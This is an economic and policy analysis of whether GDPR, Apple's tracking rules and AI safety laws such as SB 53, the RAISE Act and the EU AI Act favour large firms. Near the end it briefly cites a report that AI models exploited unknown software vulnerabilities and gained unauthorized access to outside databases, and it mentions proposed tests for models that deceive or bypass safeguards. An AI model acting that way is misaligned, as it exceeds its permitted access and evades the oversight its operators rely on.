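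France's data protection regulator had advised that, with fairly small changes, Apple could make the prompt count as valid legal consent. Publishers would then have needed to ask only once, and users would have kept the same right to refuse. That advice weakened Apple's position more than any estimate of lost revenue, because it identified a less restrictive rule that would protect users equally well.

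Italy's competition authority reached a similar conclusion in December 2025 and fined Apple €98.6 million. It too accepted that Apple could protect privacy beyond what the law required, but found the double request disproportionate. Apple disputed both decisions and maintained that the prompt applies equally to all developers, including Apple. The wording does apply equally, but Apple defined tracking so that its own advertising didn't count.

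Germany's Federal Cartel Office made that definition central to its case. In February 2025 it provisionally found that Apple was holding other companies to a stricter standard than itself. Users of other companies' apps could face up to four consent messages, compared with at most two for Apple's own, and the wording encouraged them to refuse the other companies and accept Apple. By December 2025 Apple had offered to make the messages more neutral and more alike, and the office was asking publishers and advertisers whether that would be enough. Similar wording would remove part of Apple's advantage, but Apple could still combine data from its own services, including an App Store that nearly every iPhone owner uses, and neither the law nor its own rules would treat that as tracking.

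## What GDPR and other costly rules did to smaller firms

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a public law that applies to Apple and to a two-person start-up, unlike Apple's own tracking rules, from which Apple could exempt itself through a definition. The EU adopted GDPR in April 2016, and it took effect everywhere on 25 May 2018. It is the best-measured test of whether compliance duties favour large firms, because it took effect on a single day and good records are available from websites, app stores and investment databases.

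The GDPR counts online identifiers, such as browser cookies, as personal data. A firm that handles personal data needs a legal basis, often the person's consent. It must let people see and delete their data, audit its own practices and report breaches within 72 hours. According to a presentation by the economist Jiménez Hernández, the law has no minimum firm size and affected more than 20 million firms. The presentation cites industry surveys that put the cost of compliance at about €1.7 million for small and medium-sized firms and more than €70 million for large ones. At those costs, a company with €10 billion in revenue would pay about 0.7% of it, and one with €20 million would pay 8.5%.

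The maximum GDPR fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, so a company with €10 million in revenue could be fined twice its annual revenue. In practice, most fines have been much smaller. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023), a literature review, counted 1,279 public fines by September 2022, most of them for €10,000 or less. The seven largest all went to Amazon, Meta and Google.

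### Websites kept Google and dropped its rivals

Most websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertisements, count visitors and host content. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) visited more than 27,000 popular websites throughout 2018, using a connection that made them look like a French user, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. One week after the GDPR took effect, the average site had cut about two of its 14.5 vendors. About three quarters of the drop came within two days of the deadline.

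They measured market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which squares each vendor's percentage share and adds the squares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split evenly between two firms scores 5,000. The index for all web vendors rose from 146 to 171.

| Type of vendor | Vendors per site after 1 week | Vendors per site after 27 weeks | Concentration after 1 week | Concentration after 27 weeks |
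|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −14.4% | +0.3% | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | −24.1% | −6.3% | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | −9.7% | +5.0% | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | −10.9% | −1.6% | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | −11.5% | −3.2% | +3.8% | −3.6% |

By the end of 2018 the overall effect had disappeared, though advertising was still more concentrated than before. The reason for the rebound is unclear. Websites had been adding vendors for years, so some of it may be growth that would have happened anyway. Regulators also issued no fines for these practices until December 2020, so websites may have decided it was safe to bring vendors back.

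Google gained the most, with its services rising from 28.8% to 31.9% of all links between sites and vendors in the first week. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Google and Facebook still lost customers because the whole market shrank. Facebook fell from 49.8% of sites to 45.0%. The study's main weakness is the lack of a good comparison group of websites unaffected by the GDPR. It also counts links, not prices or revenue, so it cannot show that Google was able to charge more.

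*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) uses data on more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR to six months after. After adjusting for existing trends, it finds that Google's market share rose by only 0.3 percentage points, from 29.7%. Google gained 1.4 points in analytics and 0.4 in advertising, but lost 1.1 in video and audio players. Market concentration rose by 16 points, or 1.7%, from 951, and did not clearly change among vendors other than Google.

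The gap between 17% and 1.7% probably arises because Johnson and colleagues saw what a European user saw in the first week, while Peukert and colleagues used visits from servers in California and estimated the change over six months. The GDPR therefore seems to have given Google a sharp gain in Europe that was smaller elsewhere and mostly did not last, except in advertising. The studies also counted Google differently. Johnson and colleagues treated its services as separate vendors, while Peukert and colleagues added them together. Counting Google as one company would widen the gap, since a rise in its share from 28.8% to 31.9% adds about 190 points to the index, compared with 16 in the other study.

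Peukert and colleagues could not find a clean comparison group either, because even websites outside the EU with no European audience began using fewer vendors. But they found no significant change at piracy sites, whose operators were unlikely to care about the law, which makes it less likely that an unrelated technical change caused the drop elsewhere.

Privacy probably improved somewhat. Peukert and colleagues found a lasting fall in websites' use of third-party cookies, and vendors became more open about what they collected. But Johnson and colleagues found that concentration rose by 19.3% among vendors likely to use personal data and by only 5.6% among the rest. Fewer companies were collecting people's data, and the largest had a bigger share of it.

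The GDPR did not have this effect in every market. *Data rule hanging over platform competition* (Yang, 2025) compared social media markets and found that the law reduced concentration between 2015 and 2020 and affected large companies more, though the effect was very weak after 2020. The difference may arise because social networks collect data from their own users, so the law directly restricts the leader's main business, while a web vendor depends on other companies' decisions about whom to trust.

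### The apps that disappeared

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47%. The apps that disappeared had accounted for only about 3% of usage. The missing new apps mattered more, because nobody can predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. The paper's economic model estimates the long-run loss to consumers at 32% of the value they get from apps, before counting any benefit from better privacy.

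These estimates hold only if the GDPR caused the whole change. A response from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Google caused much of it by removing old and low-quality apps. The Play Store lost more than 116,000 apps in one day, about two months before the law applied. Apple, which had always removed outdated apps, had no comparable fall in its total.

Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's enforcement of its own privacy rules, but concluded that it came too early or too late to explain the spike. They also found that 29.7% of apps that asked for sensitive permissions left within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of those that did not. The GDPR could explain that difference, but so could a clear-out by Google, which was removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. They could not use location to separate the two causes either, because 42.1% of apps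 by EU developers left in the following year, compared with 37.7% to 50% in six countries outside the EU. The Oxford response also has a weakness, since it dates Google's clear-out partly from the fall in apps that the clear-out is meant to explain.

The fall in new apps is better evidence than the exits, because the number of new apps also dropped by about half on Apple's store, which a clean-up of the Play Store would not explain. In a survey of 650 German app developers in October 2019, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one they had already developed. The survey could not reach developers who had already quit, so it may understate the damage.

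None of this shows that the leading app companies gained. Newer apps had more users on average than earlier ones, as economists would expect if an app now needed a larger audience to cover its costs. But the study did not track whether those users moved to apps from large companies.

### Fewer deals for young European companies

Companies that never get funded don't appear in data on websites or apps, so *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared investment deals in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. The difference between the two regions' changes measures the law's effect if both would otherwise have followed the same trend. The paper's first version had only about four months of data from after the law took effect.

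INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports that EU ventures had 26.1% fewer deals per month relative to American ones. The published version of the study covers January 2014 to April 2019. The reduction was 30.3% for companies up to three years old and about 31% for those that relied more on data. It was largest in GDPR's first six months, and some of it persisted for the following six.

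The weak point is the assumption that investment in America and Europe would have followed similar trends without the GDPR. An American investment boom or a European slump in the same months would look like an effect of the law. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results, which makes an American boom a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out a slump confined to Europe. American companies with European customers also had to comply, which would make the measured gap too small.

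Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, dealt with much of this problem by also comparing industries that rely heavily on data with those that do not, since a general slump in Europe should hurt both. In the data-heavy European industries, funding rounds that included American investors but no European ones fell by 19.2% relative to the others. American investors also became less likely to lead a round or invest alone. This supports the earlier result and suggests it arose partly because distant investors found it harder to judge a start-up's legal position without a local partner.

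Investment deals measure market entry, not market share. When funding for young companies falls, established ones face fewer future competitors, but customers may not notice any difference in price or choice for years.

### Why smaller firms lost more

In *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation (GDPR)*, Yun (2024) reviewed 31 studies and concluded that the GDPR modestly improved data protection, but that compliance costs fell disproportionately on smaller firms. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022) estimates that the law reduced profits by 8% and sales by 2% at the average firm operating in the EU. Since profits fell much more than sales, higher costs were probably the main cause. Profits at small technology companies fell by almost twice the average.

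Fixed costs, such as a data protection officer's salary, explain part of this. In the German survey, 85% of developers complained of administrative burdens and 48% of additional costs. For most companies, though, the effect on total costs may have been slight. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) compared EU firms with similar American ones. The EU firms cut the data they stored by 26%. Demirer and colleagues calculate that the GDPR raised the cost of data by 22% but the total cost of production by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because data is a small part of most firms' costs. The increase would be much larger for a company whose whole product is data. The estimate is based on how firms use data, so it may miss one-off legal bills.

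Customers dropped web vendors in the first week, mostly within two days of the deadline. Those vendors were still in business, so fixed costs cannot explain the losses.

**Customers' preference for known suppliers** fits that timing better. Under the GDPR, a website can share responsibility for a vendor's violations, so choosing an obscure vendor became a legal risk. A large vendor could offer more legal resources and a familiar name. In 2018, neither Google nor Facebook had joined the industry's common system for passing on users' consent, which made them more trouble to use, but websites kept them anyway. The websites' choices drove concentration, whereas economists had expected users to drive it by refusing consent to companies they didn't recognize. Johnson and colleagues found that concentration rose by about the same amount at sites with and without consent tools, and that hardly any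 sites showed users a list of vendors.

**Legal uncertainty** probably did the most harm to investment. Each EU country has its own data protection authority, and in a survey 21 of 30 said they lacked the staff, money or technical resources they needed. Decarolis and Firullo, in a paper published by the law firm Clifford Chance, argue that the authorities' differing interpretations created fragmentation and uncertainty. A large company can pay for advice in every country and survive a wrong guess, while an investor in a start-up may decide to wait. That would explain why deals fell most steeply in the first six months. Unlike an annual audit fee, uncertainty can fade as regulators publish guidance and courts decide cases.

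Large firms also imposed their reading of the law on other companies. Jia and colleagues describe how, in the month before the GDPR deadline, Google, Facebook, Amazon and Apple began tightening the terms on which other companies could use their platforms and share data. A start-up that depended on one of them had to satisfy the platform as well as the regulator. The law also made it safer to move data within a company than between companies, which favoured firms with many services. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey told Tech Monitor that big technology firms lobbied heavily while the EU was drafting the GDPR and that smaller companies are "generally not at the table". Large firms therefore had an opportunity to shape the law, but no study cited here shows that they obtained the provisions that later helped them. The fines they have paid since suggest that they did not get everything they wanted.

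These causes call for different remedies. If a vendor's customers are afraid of sharing its liability, an exemption would help the vendor less than a cheap certificate that customers trusted, or a rule that made the vendor solely responsible for its own violations.

### Cotton dust and compliance staff

Researchers have looked for the same pattern in older rules by studying share prices. If a costly rule hurts every company it covers, their shares should fall when investors learn of it. If it hurts weaker competitors more, the shares of stronger companies may rise, as Salop and Scheffman's model predicts. Maloney and McCormick (1982) applied this test to US limits on cotton dust, which causes lung disease in textile workers, and found that the rules raised some firms' share prices. Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986) disputed the result.

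Their disagreement is hard to settle because investors usually learn about safety rules gradually, through years of proposals, hearings and lawsuits, so the results depend heavily on which days a researcher treats as news. Share prices also leave out small private mills, the firms most likely to have closed. The cotton-dust case therefore shows that a safety rule might enrich the firms it regulates, but it isn't strong evidence that one did.

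For a broader measure, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic estimated the share of wages that American employers spend on compliance work. The share peaked at mid-sized firms with around 500 employees. The smallest firms probably spend a lower share because they are exempt from many rules or attract little attention from inspectors, and the largest because they can spread the cost of a compliance department over more business.

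That result complicates the claim that regulation hurts the smallest firms most. It suggests that exemptions protect the smallest firms, but that the burden then falls on companies that have just outgrown them, which may be the leader's most serious challengers. The measure leaves out payments to outside lawyers and consultants, whom small firms may rely on more. It also leaves out companies that rules deterred from starting.

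### Which results apply to AI

The fall in new apps was mostly due to the GDPR's lack of a size threshold. The law reached hobbyists with a single free app, for whom even a few days of legal work could cost more than the app would ever earn. A law that covers only companies with more than $500 million in revenue, or only models trained with very large amounts of computation, would not impose that cost on them. Critics who use the app study to predict how such a law would affect small AI developers are therefore overextending its findings.

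The results on web vendors apply better to AI, because they depend more on customers than on the vendor's size. A hospital or bank that shares responsibility for an AI system's failures has the same reason to choose a familiar developer as a website had to keep Google. Exempting small developers could make this worse. If only large developers must publish safety tests, a cautious customer may prefer a large developer because its tests are published.

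A start-up below a legal threshold has no compliance bill yet, but its investors are paying for its potential growth, so they will care about the rules it would face after it grew. Clear rules would reduce that worry, but vague rules that each country or state interprets differently would probably have some of the GDPR's effect on investment, especially from foreign investors.

Johnson and colleagues found that websites with a small share of European users cut about twice as many vendors under GDPR as those with a large share. They suspect this is because GDPR fines are based on worldwide revenue, even if a company earns little of it in Europe. An AI law with similar penalties could lead foreign developers to withdraw from a small market rather than comply, leaving its customers with fewer suppliers.

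The comparison between web vendors and AI developers is limited by two differences. Websites could easily replace vendors, often by deleting a few lines of code, while a company that has built its products around one AI model may take months to switch. Customers might therefore react more slowly to an AI law than websites did to the GDPR, but they could also stay with their choices longer. And since the price of computing power already keeps most start-ups from building frontier models, compliance costs are more likely to determine the survival of companies that adapt existing models or build smaller ones.

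## AI safety laws: who must comply, what it costs and who still enters the market

The GDPR applies to firms of every size, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose most of their duties only on companies that train very large AI models and earn more than $500 million a year. The EU's AI Act has no revenue test, so a start-up with no sales can fall under its strictest rules for general-purpose models.

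### Who must comply, and with what

All three laws set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP for the strictest duties | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
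| Revenue threshold | None | $500 million for most duties | $500 million for most duties |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | Depends on severity | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

California's *SB 53* (GovBuddy, 2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

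A large developer must publish a safety framework and then follow it. The framework has to explain how the company tests for catastrophic risks, reduces them, uses outside evaluators and protects its models from theft. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

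Frontier developers with less revenue have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law's civil fines apply only to large developers.

Governor Kathy Hochul objected that New York's original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments in March 2026 brought the law closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes some remaining differences. For example, New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California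 requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it. The subjects are the same, so a company can probably reuse much of its California paperwork.

The amended text from the New York State Senate also requires large developers to register. They may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the regulator's costs. These are "pro rata shares", but the Act does not define what they are proportional to. Equal shares would cost the smallest registered company the most relative to its revenue, which shares based on revenue would avoid. Registration had opened by mid-November 2026, when the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

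Illinois has passed a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A bipartisan draft in Congress, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would override state AI laws for three years.

The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring every provider of a general-purpose model to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Most providers must also document the model for regulators and customers. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its provider must test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

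The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The first signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and much smaller developers such as Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Cohere. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act, and no major Chinese developer was on the initial list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance in some other way.

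The split between developers that signed the Code and those that refused does not follow company size. Meta could afford compliance far more easily than Mistral or Cohere, which both signed, so cost can't explain its refusal. But a signature is only weak evidence that compliance is cheap, since a small European developer may need to sign to reassure its customers.

### Who shaped SB 53

The California Legislature (2025) names three advocacy groups as the sources of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. No AI developer is on the list. A coalition of technology trade groups and the state Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

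The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. Legislators later raised it to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which the committee explained as a response to the bill's opponents. Winshell (2025) concluded in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that industry lobbying had weakened the law.

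Industry influence on SB 53 mostly lowered compliance costs. A leading developer trying to raise its rivals' costs would have wanted to keep the audits and the lower revenue threshold. The changes also weakened oversight. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) notes that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

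SB 53's findings state that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* says much of the law codifies what they already claimed to do. Compliance therefore added little to their costs. But the law lets each company write its own framework, so a rival doesn't have to adopt Anthropic's tests or OpenAI's risk categories. It can promise less and spend less, which makes it easier to enter the market but is bad for safety.

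### What compliance costs

A reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden offers a useful comparison for the cost of SB 53. It would have required quarterly reports from companies with advanced models or very large computing clusters. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) collects several estimates of the proposed rule's cost.

The department expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year in total across at most 15 companies, which works out to 333 hours each for 15 companies or 625 each for eight. Trade groups called the estimate much too low. Government officials often base such estimates on their own judgment, and a 2018 federal review found one that was too low by as much as $270 million.

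Rinehart also asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours for the first year, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. These estimates help check whether the official figure is plausible, but they were not based on records of actual compliance costs.

The highest cost estimate, $570,000 to $815,500 a year, came from Peko Wan, who runs a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency. The company does not train frontier models, and Rinehart gives no calculation for the estimate.

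*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* estimates that a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost roughly $100 million in 2023. At the same price per operation, a run at the EU's threshold would have cost about $10 million. The table prices the official hours at $100.61 each, the rate California's economists used for lawyers, and Claude's hours at $395 each, the rate Rinehart cites for contract engineers.

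| Estimate of annual reporting cost | Amount | Share of a $100 million run | Share of a $10 million run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official hours, lawyer's wage | $33,500 | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| Claude's hours, contractor's rate | $450,300 | 0.45% | 4.5% |
| Wan's upper figure | $815,500 | 0.8% | 8.2% |

Even the highest estimate of compliance costs is less than 1% of the cost of one training run at the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Compliance is an even smaller share of total spending for a company that trains several models a year and also pays for research, failed runs and computing power to serve customers. But the share will rise for companies that only just cross the threshold, because training a model of that size gets cheaper as chips improve.

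These estimates cover only reporting, not testing, better security or delayed releases. SB 53 requires a company to keep the promises in its framework, so much of the remaining cost depends on what it promised. The EU's duties to test models and reduce risks will cost more than a quarterly report, and they also apply to models that are much cheaper to train.

### Where the "compliance trap" figures come from

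Opponents of AI regulation often cite much more alarming figures. A 2026 commentary in Fortune says that PerceptIn, a self-driving start-up, budgeted $10,000 to comply with American AI rules but faced costs of more than $344,000 per project, and later went out of business. It also says that Harvard Kennedy School researchers found a "compliance trap", in which a 200% increase in fixed compliance costs cuts a start-up's operating margin from 13% to −7%.

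Both sets of figures come from Wu and Liu (2023), who identify themselves in *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* as PerceptIn's chief operating officer and chief executive. The Harvard label probably comes from Kennedy School Review's *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back*, a shorter version of the paper.

The costs arose in Europe, China and Japan, not the United States. The $10,000 was PerceptIn's budget for dealing with regulators on a pilot project in a European city, which ended up costing $200,000. In China the company spent $300,000 a year on a test site because no testing rules existed. In Japan it spent $500,000 over two years, much of it on marketing to win officials' confidence. The $344,000 is an average per deployment, so comparing it with the budget for one European pilot is misleading.

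The fall in profit margin to −7% comes from a simulation with invented accounts. A start-up's fixed compliance cost rises from $200,000 to $600,000 on revenue of $2 million, which turns a $260,000 profit into a $140,000 loss. The company labelled a "tech giant" has revenue of $20 million, and its margin falls from 22% to 20%. SB 53 would exempt both companies from most of its duties, because even the larger one's revenue is a twenty-fifth of the law's threshold.

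None of these figures concerns frontier safety rules, but they do illustrate how a fixed cost hurts a small company. PerceptIn's experience also shows the danger of vague rules, since each answer it gave European officials led to more questions. As a remedy, Wu and Liu proposed a global standard and a consumer protection agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

Fortune's complaint is stronger against laws on particular uses of AI. A company that sells software for screening job applicants may face record-keeping rules in California, impact assessments in Colorado and bias audits in New York City, each with its own definitions. According to the commentary, a team of three often has the same basic duties as a company of a thousand. These laws could well have the effects that researchers found after the GDPR, but that is a poor argument against a law with a $500 million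 threshold.

### Why so few companies train frontier models

Frontier AI was already concentrated when these laws took effect. In October 2025, three months before SB 53 came into force, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts believed only a few models exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to models above that threshold from the largest companies. The EU's duties were then two months old, too recent to have reduced the number of developers.

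The need for computing power explains the lack of new entrants far better than compliance costs do. A single training run at the American threshold costs a newcomer about $100 million, more than 100 times the highest estimate of the annual reporting cost. The newcomer must raise that money before it has a product, and find a cloud company or chipmaker willing to supply enough chips. It also needs researchers, who are scarce. Compliance takes little of their time, since even Claude's estimate of 1,140 hours is less than one full-time job.

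The R Street Institute cites falling prices and a changing technical lead, which suggest that the leading AI developers compete hard with each other. Falling prices are weaker evidence about whether new companies can enter the market, because five or six established companies could cut prices for years without a new one joining them.

Start-ups can enter the market without paying for a frontier training run by building products on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The Chinese developer DeepSeek releases such models, and Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* lists its V4 as a frontier model. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the strongest closed models by some months. Customers who find the leading developers too expensive can also switch to open-weight models, which limits how far any safety rule could raise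 prices.

Chip policy may matter more to these competitors than safety law does. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists export controls on chips among the policies Anthropic has supported. Controls that keep advanced chips from Chinese developers deny some of Anthropic's closest open-weight competitors an input they need. The national security case for these controls may be sound, but they are a stronger candidate than SB 53 for a public rule that shields American AI companies from competition.

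### The charge of capture and Amodei's reply

The capture argument holds that, whatever compliance costs today, a light reporting law establishes the regulator and the categories, and the companies that helped design it will be best placed when stricter rules follow. The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued in 2025 that AI safety rules are prone to capture. Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking such capture. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, wants lawmakers to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than model development.

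Anthropic's conduct fits part of that story. Amodei writes that the company helped pass the laws in California, New York and Illinois, and that it is now time for "more serious and binding regulation". Anthropic also intends to spend substantial money supporting its proposals. This conduct would also fit a sincere belief that the danger has grown. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that AI models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases, so Anthropic's word is not the only evidence of the danger.

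Amodei replied to Sacks that these rules spare smaller companies. This is true of SB 53 as it stands. Whether it holds more generally depends on what happens when a small company grows, when it publishes its model's weights, and when a law requires approval before release.

### Growing past the threshold

A company that crosses the $500 million revenue threshold takes on all of SB 53's remaining duties at once, but the added cost is small for a company that size. Wan's upper estimate would be 0.16% of its revenue, compared with 0.8% at the original threshold of $100 million. A growing company also has some time to prepare, because the threshold applies to the previous year's revenue.

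Investors may worry more about which companies the law will cover in five years. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. It is directed to favour definitions that let a company know before training whether the rules will apply, which should reduce the uncertainty. But the legislature also found that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Ziosi treats California's choice of which companies to cover as still open.

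The revenue threshold also leaves a gap in safety. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing could train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and avoid most of SB 53, unless a large company controls it. The first version of New York's law would have covered such a laboratory because it counted what a developer spent on training, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Revenue is a better measure than training spending of a developer's ability to pay, but a worse measure of danger.

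Amodei's reply is weakest in Europe, where a start-up whose model is trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must meet all the systemic-risk duties, whatever its revenue. The Code offers small firms simpler ways to comply, but a developer that has just spent $10 million on its first large model still has to pay for testing and security that SB 53 would not require of it.

### Open-weight developers

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model. An open-weight developer can do none of this once people have downloaded the weights, and a user can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

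SB 53 mostly allows for the fact that closed developers have a kind of control over users that open developers lack. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, so it isn't at fault for not reporting misuse it never learned about. Its framework must describe how it reduces risks, but the law does not require that kind of control over users.

The law also seems to exempt small companies that fine-tune a downloaded frontier model. The original model is covered, but a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. The European Commission's guidelines instead generally treat a company as the provider of a modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original training computation.

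According to A&O Shearman, the first version of New York's law had a separate rule for models that cost more than $5 million and were made by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's outputs. Distillation is one of the cheapest ways to catch up with a leading developer. The amended law has no such rule, which helps competition but leaves out some models that may be nearly as dangerous as the ones they copy.

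Rules that require safe results are a bigger threat to open-weight developers. Amodei proposes letting the government block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. Nobody can recall weights from every computer that has a copy, so a regulator would have to judge before release what other people might do with them. It could reasonably demand more evidence than it would from a closed developer, and some open-weight models would never pass. Closed developers would gain from this, but the rules would be more than a moat because the extra danger is real. Exempting companies with low revenue would solve the competition problem only by ignoring that danger.

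### Blocking release until a model passes

SB 53 lets a developer publish its transparency report on the day it releases a model, and nobody has to approve it. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California sets no safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

Amodei wants Congress to go further and treat AI models somewhat like aircraft. Models above a compute threshold would undergo tests for cybersecurity risks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Either a government agency or private organizations authorized and inspected by the government could run the tests. The essay's outline of the plan includes no revenue exemption. If the final bill had none, Amodei's reply to Sacks would not apply to Anthropic's own main proposal.

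Waiting could cost a start-up much more than paperwork does. If it spends $10 million a month and has to hold back its only new model for three months, the delay costs it $30 million, nearly 37 times Wan's upper estimate. An established developer also loses time, but it can keep selling its previous model while it waits.

Amodei's own essay partly supports Sacks's warning about long queues. Amodei expects AI to produce so many new drugs that it will "jam or overload" the FDA unless the agency changes. He argues that AI itself needs stricter control because its dangers are greater, but even if he is right, an AI regulator with too few testers would have the same backlog.

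The leaders would reach the threshold first and have to help a new regulator work out its tests, while followers could prepare for tests they had already seen. A regulator could add to the followers' advantage by deciding quickly on any closed model no more capable than one it has already approved. It could also publish its pass criteria and commit to a deadline. Approval might then cost the leaders more than their challengers. If the criteria were vague and the testers few, the approval process would protect established companies in the way that AT&T's slow regulator protected AT&T.

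California is moving towards more outside checks on AI developers. A 2026 law creates government-credentialed auditors whom developers may choose to hire, and courts may consider these audits in later lawsuits over harm from AI. Cautious customers could start to expect an audit, even from developers not legally required to have one. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification, embedded auditors and kill switches.

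### Whether AI will make compliance cheap

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that AI will do much of the compliance work. AI systems could run safety tests, probe other models for weaknesses, draft transparency reports, track changes in the law and answer regulators' questions. It also suggests that lawmakers write rules that take effect only once automation has brought the cost of complying below a set level. This would help small developers most, because it would postpone a rule until they could afford to comply.

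The argument is convincing for paperwork, but by the estimates above, paperwork was never the main barrier for frontier developers. It matters more to small companies covered by rules with no size threshold, such as the team that sells hiring software.

The paper acknowledges that automation helps less with work that needs human judgment and does not shorten a fixed waiting period. Nor can it shorten a queue unless the regulator also automates its work. A small developer might have to buy compliance software from one of the leaders it competes with, or show that competitor confidential test results. If reports become almost free to produce, legislators may ask for many more of them, while the staff who check them remain expensive.

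## The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a private body to write a common safety standard, which would give three of the strongest competitors in AI a large part in deciding how to judge every developer's safety. A common standard would also take away the freedom that SB 53 gives each developer to write its own safety framework.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that the three companies were working on the idea together. The body's reported name, tasks and timetable all come from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

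### Hassabis's proposal

The plan began with *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July 2026. It called on the United States to create a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The AI industry would pay most of the new body's costs, because testing needs highly paid experts and a great deal of computing power. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI.

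At first, developers would voluntarily share frontier models up to 30 days before release. Tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and signs that a model deceives people or tries to bypass its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the US market.

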